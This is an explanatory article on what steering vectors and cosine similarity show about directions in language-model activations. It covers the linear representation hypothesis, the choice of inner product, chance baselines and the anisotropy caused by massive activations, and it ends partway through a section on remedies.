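# What cosine similarity and steering vectors reveal about directions in a language model's activations

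## Activations, directions and the claim that a direction stands for a concept

A language model predicts the next word of a text using long lists of numbers. Researchers have tried for years to work out whether particular directions in the space of these lists stand for particular concepts, such as honesty, fear or the French language. They mainly use two tools. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the model's internal state to change what it writes. The most common way to make one is to subtract the average of one set of lists from the average of another. Cosine similarity is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction.

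Suppose a researcher runs some fearful texts and some calm ones through a model and subtracts the mean activation on the calm texts from the mean on the fearful texts. When she adds the resulting vector to the model's activations as it generates text, the continuations turn anxious. She builds a vector for anger in the same way and finds that the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Her experiment supports some of the following claims much better than others: the model has a direction for fear, that direction lies near the direction for anger, and the two are close because both emotions are unpleasant.

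### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a starting list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list, partly from what is already there and partly from the lists at earlier tokens, and adds it on:

state after the layer = state before the layer + the layer's contribution

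Each layer adds to the list rather than overwriting it, so the list behaves like a running total. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) call it the residual stream in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, citing *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, it holds 1,600 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. The list at one layer for one token is called an activation.

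A list of 1,600 numbers is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point. Nothing in the arithmetic goes beyond what works in three. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, so for h = (2, 1, 5) and v = (4, 3, 0) it is 8 + 3 + 0 = 11. Divide by the length of v, which is 5, and the answer, 2.2, is the projection of h onto v: how far h extends along v's direction. The third entry of h could be anything, since v does not extend that way. (Cosine similarity divides by the length of h as well.)

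A probe uses this arithmetic to read. It is a simple classifier that learns a vector w and a threshold from labelled examples, so that w·h comes out above the threshold when a text has some property and below it when it doesn't. Steering uses the same kind of list to write. At a chosen layer the researcher replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength, and every later layer then computes from the altered state.

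### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that concepts correspond to directions in this space. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a compact version. At any given layer, an activation is a fixed vector b plus a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the amount of its concept present:

h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

The directions have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to one another. If activations are built like this, the dot product (h − b)·v₁ measures how much of concept 1 is present, because the near-right angles make the other terms almost vanish. Adding v₁ multiplied by the difference between the desired and measured amounts then sets the concept to the desired level. If v₁ and v₂ overlap, the measurement of concept 1 also includes a contribution from concept 2, equal to α₂ times v₁·v₂.

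So the hypothesis has two parts. A linear probe can recover a concept from the activation, and adding the concept's direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) calls these representation formation and representation use, and criticises the literature for conflating them. A probe with near-perfect accuracy shows that the activation contains the information in an accessible form, but later layers may not use it.

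Even reading a property from activations with a linear probe depends on exactly how the property is defined. The survey describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small model that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached 99% accuracy when they classified the stone on a square as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, but only 62–75% when they classified it as black or white. The second result alone looks like evidence against a linear representation. This is why Lee and colleagues want every claim of linear representation to name its model, layer, property and dataset. Without those details, the strong version of the hypothesis (every feature a network uses is a direction) already has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version (some features are directions) is nearly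 impossible to refute, since one can always say that a failed case wasn't one of the features meant.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, split the hypothesis in a slightly different way and ask more of the writing half: adding the vector should change the target concept without changing others. Their setting is the very end of the model, where the mathematics is exact. There the probability of the next word y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the final activation and γ(y) is a vector that the model stores for the word y. Compare "queen" with "king", and the normalising constants cancel:

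log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The difference between the two stored vectors therefore measures gender perfectly, at least for this pair of words. Adding it to λ raises the odds of "queen", but it also shifts the odds of the French "roi" against the English "king" unless the gender difference is at right angles to the language difference. Changing gender without changing language generally requires a different vector. Park and colleagues show that the vector that measures gender and the vector that changes it align under a suitable definition of angle, which may not be the ordinary one.

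A probe trained on examples can also learn differences that merely correlate with the concept it is meant to detect. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for gender could pick up some of the difference between French and English, and its accuracy on similar text would not reveal this.

It's unclear how much of this applies to the rest of the network. The proofs cover only the last layer, while experiments mostly find that probing and steering work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list the mismatch as an open problem.

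*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects rather than a single hypothesis. On this account, probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. The difference shows when the units change. If the first entry of every activation were multiplied by ten, as when converting centimetres to millimetres, a steering vector would need a first entry ten times as large to produce the same shift, while a probe would need one a tenth as large to give the same reading.

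### From word analogies to steering

The idea that directions carry meaning became popular with word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers whatever its context. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described what became the standard example. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word by cosine similarity is "queen". The search for the nearest word excluded the three words used in the calculation.

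Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed that proviso and found that the nearest word was the starting word ("king", in the example) in 93% of cases. Even with the proviso, a method could find many plurals without using the right direction. Ignoring the subtraction and returning the starting word's nearest neighbour scored 70% on plurals, and moving in the opposite direction scored 45%, because a plural such as "bananas" lies so close to "banana" that almost any small step will find it.

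The regularities were real, but the famous analogy test had exaggerated them. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, replaced it with a better test. They compared the offsets of correctly matched pairs (France to Paris, China to Beijing) with the offsets of shuffled pairs (France to Beijing, China to Paris). If country names sit in one region of the space and capitals in another, all of these offsets will be roughly parallel, even if the vectors don't encode which capital belongs to which country. The vectors encode that relation only if the matched offsets are more parallel than the shuffled ones, as they were for several popular sets of word vectors.

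Steering applied the same arithmetic inside language models. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used numerical optimisation to find, for a given sentence, a vector that made GPT-2 produce that sentence almost word for word. They then averaged these vectors separately over positive and negative reviews and used the difference between the two averages to flip a sentence's sentiment. The difference had no effect on "the desserts were very bland" at its original size, but multiplying it by 1.5 changed the sentence to "the desserts were very tasty".

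Turner and colleagues compute a steering vector without optimisation. Their method, activation addition, subtracts the activations on one prompt from those on another (for example, "Love" minus "Hate") and adds the result to the residual stream. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it.

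A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs, each consisting of the same multiple-choice question followed by an answer letter that did or did not match some behaviour. Most later work follows this difference-of-means method. In Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the answer that showed corrigibility (roughly, willingness to let people change it) was 0.57. Adding the vector raised it to 0.83, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also reports uneven results, with steering working on average for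 many behaviours but having no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some prompts.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) extracted directions for truthfulness, emotion and other concepts. It treated "reading" and "control" as different tasks and warned that a direction good for reading a concept may not be good for controlling it.

### Five claims in one sentence

When someone writes that a direction v "means fear", they may be claiming any of the following.

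- v detects fear: the projection onto v tells fearful texts from others.
- v causes fear: adding v makes the model's output more fearful.
- v affects fear and little else.
- v is the only such direction.
- v's angles to other directions mirror relations of meaning, so that fear lies closer to anger than to, say, punctuality.

Detection and causation need different evidence. To test whether v detects the concept, one can measure its accuracy on labelled texts, preferably texts unlike the ones that produced v. To test whether v affects behaviour, one has to intervene on the activations and compare the result with a control. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of the same length as v, since a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model. *Representation Engineering* adds two experiments. The first removes the component along v and checks whether the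 behaviour suffers, which tests whether the model needs that component. The second removes the concept entirely and restores only v, which tests whether v is enough to produce the behaviour.

Whether v seems to affect little else depends on how thoroughly one tests for other effects. Turner and colleagues checked that the model still predicted text unrelated to weddings about as well with the wedding vector added, and Panickssery and colleagues found little change on a broad test of general knowledge. These are reasonable checks that a vector hasn't broken the model, but they would not catch a fear vector that also made the model more apologetic.

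Researchers test much less often whether v is the only direction for the concept, and there is reason to doubt that it is. Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviours from several styles of prompt, and the vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well. If several directions can steer the same behaviour, then successful steering with v can't establish that v is *the* direction for the concept. It is also unclear which direction to use when measuring angles to other vectors.

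An invented model shows how a direction can detect a concept without meeting any of the other conditions for standing for it. Each of the model's activations has three numbers. The first is high after a fearful passage, but no later layer uses it. The second is high when the narrator writes as "I", and later layers use it to choose pronouns. The third makes the next sentence fearful, but the model sets it only at a full stop. A researcher records activations one word before the full stop, where the third number is always zero. Her fearful texts are diary entries and her calm texts are encyclopaedia articles. The mean activation is (4, 3, 0) for the fearful texts and (0, 0, 0) for the calm ones, so subtracting the second from the first gives her the fear vector v = (4, 3, 0).

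The direction v works well as a detector. The projection onto v is 5 for a fearful diary, 3.2 for a fearful article, (4, 0, 0), 1.8 for a calm diary, (0, 3, 0), and 0 for a calm article. A threshold of 2.5 sorts all four correctly, including the two kinds of text that she never collected, so the result would satisfy a reviewer who asked for a test on new data.

Then she adds v to the model's activations. The only effect is that the text switches to the first person, so v doesn't cause fear. The direction (1, 0, 0) is also a better detector of fear than v, because its reading doesn't depend on who is narrating. The direction that does produce fear, (0, 0, 1), is at right angles to v, and her data contain no evidence of it.

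Her angry texts are diary entries too. The model does not represent anger at this layer, so the anger vector is (0, 3, 0). Its dot product with v is 9 and the two vectors have lengths 3 and 5, so their cosine similarity is 9/15, or 0.6. This similarity comes entirely from the diaries' first-person narration.

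## Cosine similarity and the choice of inner product

The 0.6 between the invented fear and anger vectors came from the diaries, but it also came from a formula that could have been different. Cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

where |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways.

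Cosine similarity divides out the vectors' lengths, so (4, 3, 0) and (400, 300, 0) count as identical. For some purposes, though, length matters. Yao and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Arditi and colleagues, who computed a difference-of-means vector for refusing requests and used it in two ways. They added it to activations, where its length determines how much the activations change, and they removed the activations' component along it, where its length makes no difference. If two vectors have a cosine of 1, removing either has the same effect, but adding one might do nothing noticeable while adding the other makes the generated text unusable.

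The formula also gives every entry of the list the same weight. In mathematics an inner product is any rule of the form

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. If M is diagonal, this is just a dot product with a separate weight on each entry. The ordinary dot product sets all the weights to 1. Any other M brings its own lengths, its own right angles and its own cosines, so someone who reports a cosine has already picked an M, usually without saying so.

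### How large a cosine arises by chance

If u is fixed and v points in a random direction in d dimensions, their cosine is usually close to zero. If we rotate the axes so that u lies along the first one and scale v to length 1, the cosine is the first entry of v. That entry averages zero because v is as likely to point in any direction as in the opposite one. The squares of v's entries add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d. At d = 4096, the size of the activations in several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore more than six standard deviations from the average for random directions.

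Real activations don't spread evenly over all directions, and this raises the chance level a great deal. Let x and y be independent draws with mean zero and covariance Σ, the matrix that records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. For a fixed x, the average of (x·y)² is xᵀΣx. Averaging over x as well gives tr Σ², where tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average squared length of each vector is tr Σ. So the typical size of a chance cosine is about

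√(tr Σ²) / tr Σ

If all the variance is spread evenly across k directions, the chance level is 1/√k. With 30 such directions it is 0.18, regardless of how many dimensions the activations have. With a milder imbalance, where 40 of the 4,096 directions have ten times the standard deviation of the rest, the chance level is 0.079, five times the naive figure.

A cosine of 0.2 could thus be thirteen standard deviations from chance or barely one. This assumes a mean of zero; a large shared mean raises all the cosines. The safest baseline is probably to build many vectors for unrelated properties by the same method and measure how large their cosines get.

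### Rescaling that changes only the cosines

Even a cosine far above chance may be an accident of how training stored its result. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed this for matrix factorisation, a method that recommender systems use. It gives each user and each item a short vector and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. If the second entry of every user vector is multiplied by ten and the second entry of every item vector is divided by ten, the tens cancel in each dot product and every prediction stays the same, but the cosine between two items can change.

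The cosines between items do not. Take the items (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the user (3, 2). The predictions are 5 and 1, and the items have cosine 0. After the change the user is (3, 20) and the items are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The predictions are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the items is now

(1 − 0.01) / (1 + 0.01) = 0.98

Multiplying the second entry of each item vector by ten, instead of shrinking it, gives a cosine of −0.98. The same two items can therefore have almost any cosine in models that make identical recommendations. More generally, the user vectors can be multiplied by a diagonal matrix D and the item vectors by D⁻¹ without changing the recommendations.

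Whether training determines D depends on how it penalises large numbers. One common objective penalises the product of the two learned matrices, which rescaling doesn't change, so rescaled versions are equally good solutions. Another penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately. In the example, the squared second entries add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 before rescaling and 400.02 after it, so training would not produce the rescaled version. With this penalty, the solution is unique except for rotations, which don't change cosines.

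Steck and colleagues note that the first training objective, which leaves the rescaling D undetermined, tends to predict better on new data than the second, which penalises the vectors separately. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, moderate choices of D gave very different similarities between items. The second objective gives unique cosine similarities, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

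*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts this mathematics but disputes the conclusion. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, it rules out rescaling, which would change the lengths. Normalising after training does not help, because it leaves the cosines unchanged. The vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), for example, have a cosine of 0.98 both before and after. Bouhsine treats a choice of metric as a hypothesis about the geometry, reasonable only if the training objective respects that geometry. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Steck and colleagues also blame the freedom in the learned vectors rather than the cosine, and their first remedy is to train on cosine similarity.

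### How much of this carries over to transformers

Steck and colleagues expected deep models to have the same problem or a larger one, since training may regularise each layer differently, but their proofs don't cover such models. In a transformer, whether the problem arises depends on where in the network one measures cosine similarity.

The parallel is nearly exact at the output. The probability of a word depends on the dot product of the final activation λ and the word's stored vector γ. Park and colleagues point out that multiplying all the word vectors by any invertible matrix A, and all the final activations by the transpose of A⁻¹, leaves every probability unchanged. This permits shears and rotations as well as the stretches in D. The training objective depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so Park and colleagues conclude that training does not pick out an inner product.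 Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would narrow the choice somewhat, as the separate penalties do for recommender systems, but penalizing large weights has no obvious connection to meaning.

Attention has the same freedom. The model computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, and their dot product helps determine how much the first token draws on the second. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves these dot products unchanged, but it can change the cosine between two queries or between two keys. Yao and colleagues infer that such a cosine isn't a property of what the model computes. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to the token's position, which restricts the matrices one can use, but the cosine still depends on which of them is chosen.

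Cosine similarity is less arbitrary in the residual stream because of normalisation. Without it, one could stretch the stream and adjust the matrices through which each layer reads and writes to compensate. Before a layer reads an activation, most current models divide it by the root mean square of its entries, which is its Euclidean length divided by √d. For example, the activations (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so the model divides both by the same number. Stretching the second entry tenfold gives (3, 40) and (4, 30), with lengths 40.1 and 30.3, so the model divides them by different numbers. The next matrix can undo the stretch, but it can't also undo the unequal divisions, because the model applies the same matrix to every activation. The only linear changes that the matrices can fully compensate for are rotations and uniform scaling, and neither alters a cosine.

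So the model computes with Euclidean length in the residual stream, and cosines there are not arbitrary in the way that cosines between items can be. But they still may not measure similarity of meaning. Normalisation uses the length of the whole activation, and only to set the overall scale. The effect of a particular direction then depends on the matrices that follow, which may amplify one direction and nearly remove another. Models also multiply each normalised entry by its own learned factor before applying these matrices. A factor of ten on the second entry changes the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, −1) from 0 to −0.98, so cosines at the same layer of the same model can differ depending on whether one measures them before or after this step.

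### Neurons as a privileged basis

Because a model's weights can be adjusted to cancel out a rotation of the residual stream, there is no strong reason to look for meaning in its individual entries. This argument doesn't apply to neurons. Each layer contains a block called an MLP, which computes several thousand numbers, called neurons, and passes each one separately through a nonlinear function. Suppose that function replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Adjusting the surrounding weights therefore can't generally cancel out a rotation of the neurons. The architecture singles out the neuron axes, and researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

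If each neuron represented one thing, we could describe what the model is computing by listing its active neurons, without measuring angles between directions. For years, most of the field thought such a description was hopeless because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated inputs. The most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Opinion has shifted quickly in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn a new, larger set of directions for this purpose. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations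 as two "poles" and estimates that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, cites two critics of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks it is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works.

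In follow-up work, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of one model's neuron activations to zero on each pass, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. That model sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, and the 92.2% leaves out a block that is always on. They also concede that some neurons have several unrelated roles. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss and counted the neurons that each of 23 open models needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A description with that many neurons isn't easy to read, even if each neuron is easy to interpret. The count doesn't test Cammarata's 90%, which is about what neurons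 mean rather than how many a model needs.

Anthropic has studied what neurons write to the residual stream. Each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so it behaves like a steering vector that is active only in certain contexts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so it looks incoherent only when judged by its inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used such output vectors to steer open models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons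 usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The architecture fixes the axes of neuron activations but not their units, so it does not supply a metric. The vectors that neurons write lie in the residual stream, so comparing two of them raises the same questions as comparing any two steering vectors. Comparing two lists of neuron activations brings back the matrix D. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms, one of which is a plain weighted sum. Doubling the weights in that sum and halving the vector that the neuron writes leaves the model's output unchanged, but doubles the neuron's entry in every list.

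### Inner products from word vectors and covariance

Park and colleagues propose using a causal inner product, which puts all causally separable concepts at right angles. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Language and gender qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian translation do not, because a word can't be the outcome of both. Under a causal inner product, the vector for measuring a concept also aligns with the vector for changing it.

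To find one, they assume that if someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, each word equally likely, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on any separable concept. They also need as many mutually separable concepts as the space has dimensions, which means 4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model that they tested. With these premises the choice narrows to a family, whose simplest member is

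M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

the inverse covariance of the word vectors. This cures the ambiguity at the output: if someone replaces every γ with Aγ, the covariance changes in just the way needed to leave all the cosines alone. But the premises still leave d positive numbers free, one per dimension, and Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for fixing them. They set them all to 1. Other values would keep the chosen concepts at right angles and change the cosines between vectors that mix several concepts.

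They tested the result on 27 concepts and found that the vectors for most pairs were nearly at right angles. The exceptions mostly made sense. Ten concepts about verb forms overlapped, and capitalisation overlapped with most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all its nouns. The vectors also worked as interventions. Adding the gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word, and in similar contexts it did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king".

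*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this orthogonality occurs practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. The objection is serious because, once the word vectors' variance is evened out, two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Almost any pair would therefore have a near-zero cosine, whether or not the concepts are separable. The overlaps among related concepts and the interventions are better evidence than the orthogonality. The causal inner product is still used, for instance in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026).

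Whitening applies a similar idea to activations at any layer. It subtracts the mean activation and rescales so that every direction has the same variance, which amounts to setting M = Σ⁻¹. The chance level falls back to 1/√d, and any stretch of the kind Steck and colleagues describe cancels out. The premise is that a unit of natural variation should count equally in every direction. That seems sensible if a few high-variance directions carry nothing of interest, but less so if low-variance directions are mostly noise, because a direction with a ten-thousandth of the usual variance is magnified a hundredfold. Σ is also hard to estimate, since it has 8.4 million distinct entries at d = 4096.

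The formulas for whitening and the causal inner product both invert a covariance, but they can give different results. Whitening uses Σ, which describes how activations vary from text to text, while the causal inner product uses Cov(γ), which describes how the stored vectors vary from word to word. For two directions in the space of final activations, such as steering vectors, the causal inner product is M = Cov(γ), with no inverse. It gives extra weight to directions along which the stored vectors differ a lot, because moving an activation in those directions changes the odds of many words.

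### Metrics pulled back from behaviour

One can also define the distance between two activations by how differently the model behaves when it has them. For a small change δ to an activation, the divergence between the old and new next-word probabilities is approximately ½ δᵀGδ, with

G = JᵀFJ

Here J is the Jacobian, which gives the resulting change in the final activation, and F is the covariance of the word vectors under the model's current probabilities. Mathematicians call G a pullback metric because it carries a distance between outputs back to the activations. At the final layer J is the identity, and G is the same as the Cov(γ) of the causal inner product, except that each word is weighted by its probability in this context. If only "king" and "queen" are plausible, a change has almost no length under G when the two word vectors have equal components along it.

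The drawback is that G varies from one activation to the next. Two directions may be nearly parallel after the model reads one sentence and nearly perpendicular after it reads another, in which case no single number measures how similar the directions for fear and anger are.

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue against steering the final layer by adding a probe's vector directly to an activation, because probes and activations are different kinds of object. Their alternative, dual steering, converts the activation into the average word vector that the model predicts from it, adds the probe's vector to that average, and converts the result back into an activation. They prove that, among all activations with the desired probe reading, this method finds one whose output distribution diverges least from the original. In one test, they steered Gemma-3-4B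 from plain verbs towards third-person forms in a sentence that could continue with "maintain" or "operate". Direct addition shifted some probability to the word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it straight to "maintains" and "operates". The proof assumes a good probe and covers only vectors that feed directly into a probability distribution.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) use the shape of a model's intermediate activations to measure distance. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, which is a loop for weekdays. They then fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities and compared distances along the two curves.

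| Task | Correlation with behaviour, distance along the curve | Correlation with behaviour, straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These correlations make the method look slightly better than it is. Any two curves that pass through the same points in the same order at roughly even spacing will have nearly proportional distances, so the near-perfect correlations for letters and ages mostly confirm order and spacing. The interventions are more convincing. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation along the curve, probability shifted through the neighbouring days in turn, whereas moving it in a straight line made probability jump between days that aren't adjacent. Near the midpoint of the straight line, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any day of the week.

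Curvature can also make the cosine between concept vectors misleading. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday have a cosine of −0.90, although both mean "one day later". No single M for the whole space can make these steps parallel.

### Why each choice needs its own argument

Yao and colleagues observe that none of the usual versions of the linear representation hypothesis requires an inner product. Concepts can be directions, and probes can read them, in a space where angles aren't defined. Anyone who reports a cosine as evidence has to choose an inner product, and the hypothesis doesn't justify that choice. Normalisation justifies Euclidean cosines as facts about the residual stream, but experiments are needed to show whether they predict side effects.

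In the invented model, the cosine between the fear vector, (4, 3, 0), and the anger vector, (0, 3, 0), depends heavily on the inner product. The Euclidean cosine is 0.6. The third number is always zero where the researcher records, so we can leave it out. Suppose she whitens using a collection in which 2% of the texts are fearful and half are in the first person, independently of each other. The standard deviations of the first two numbers are then 0.56 and 1.5, so the vectors become (7.1, 2) and (0, 2), and their cosine drops to 0.27. If half the texts were fearful, it would be 0.71. A metric pulled back from behaviour gives no weight to the first number, because no later layer uses it, so the cosine is exactly 1. That value is right for steering, since adding either vector only switches the text to the first person. It would badly mislead anyone using the vectors as detectors, because only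 the fear vector responds to fear.

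## The component that all activations share

The chance levels for cosine similarity worked out above assume that activations average to zero, but in real models they don't. A simple example shows how much this matters. If a set of vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, every pair has a cosine of 0. If we then add the same vector of length 3 to each of them, at right angles to them all, the dot product of any two results is 3² + 0 = 9, and each result has length √(3² + 1²) = √10. Every pair now has a cosine of 9/10, even though the differences between the vectors haven't changed.

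If two of the original vectors have cosine s instead of 0, their cosine after the addition is (9 + s)/10. This is 0.8 for exact opposites and 1 for identical vectors, so the cosines of all other pairs fall between those values. With a common vector of length 10, the range shrinks to between 0.98 and 1.

In a language model, two activations from unrelated texts often have a high cosine similarity, a property known as anisotropy. A raw cosine of 0.9 therefore means very little unless we know the typical cosine between arbitrary pairs of activations.

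### Early measurements

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the effect in GPT-2 and two other models. In GPT-2, randomly chosen words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, rising to nearly 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the activations occupy a narrow cone, and corrected for this by subtracting the average cosine of random pairs. If random pairs average 0.99, for example, two occurrences of "dog" with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than random pairs are on average, even though 0.95 without the correction would suggest that context hardly affects the word.

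Subtracting a baseline recovers the sign of the original cosine but not its size. In the example above, subtracting the baseline of 0.9 from (9 + s)/10 leaves s/10, a tenth of the original cosine. The amount of shrinkage depends on the length of the common vector, so differences from the baseline are hard to compare between layers or models.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a handful of entries in the activation. A cosine is a sum of one term per entry, so they could calculate each entry's contribution. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 entries contributed 97% of the average cosine. In two layers of another model, XLNet, a single entry contributed 99%. These outlier dimensions, which they call rogue dimensions, also determined which pairs looked similar. After they deleted one entry from BERT's second-to-last layer, the new cosines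 accounted for only 5% of the variance in the old ones.

The models' predictions depended on entries other than the dominant ones. Setting the dominant entries to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predicted words. The dominant entries responded mostly to full stops and to the first token of the input.

### Massive activations

Current models have the same outliers on a larger scale. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten models, including Llama-3.1-70B. In the middle layers, the first principal component, which is the direction in which the activations vary most, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The cause is massive activations, enormous values that early layers write at a few tokens, usually including the first. These tokens serve as attention sinks, where later layers can direct attention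 that they don't need elsewhere.

The effect comes from training and varies by layer. In Pythia-160M, the first component accounted for 5% of the variance in the initial activations, 93% after layer 3 and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, it stayed near 4% or 5% at every layer. The share also depends on which tokens are included. Leaving out the first token reduced it from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

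These are shares of variance, which don't determine the cosines between activations. Suppose ordinary activations have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, while one token in 128 has the value 200 along an axis the others don't use. That axis accounts for 99.7% of the variance, yet any two ordinary activations have a cosine of 0. Cosines can also be high when the variance share is low. In GPT-2, leaving out the first token cut the share from 97% to 4%, but Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine of 0.62 among the remaining tokens. A vector present equally in every activation raises all the cosines without adding variance.

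Later layers do use the massive activations. When Delisle and Tan fixed the first component at its average value in a middle layer, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 4.6 and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 2.6 to 8.4. Doing the same to a random direction had almost no effect. This differs from Timkey and van Schijndel's 2021 result, probably because they altered the last layer, after which no attention takes place.

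However, the component carries little information about what a text means. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion, and removing the component changed their average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. It also predicts almost nothing about word frequency. The component mostly interferes with comparing concepts, and not only when measuring cosines. One of Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders accounted for 99.96% of the variance in Qwen's activations but missed 33% of the variance outside this component.

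### Subtracting, removing and rescaling

There are several remedies, and a small example shows how they differ. Take four activations with two entries each, where the first entry is an outlier:

(90, 1), (90, −1), (110, 1), (110, −1)

Every pair has a cosine above 0.999.

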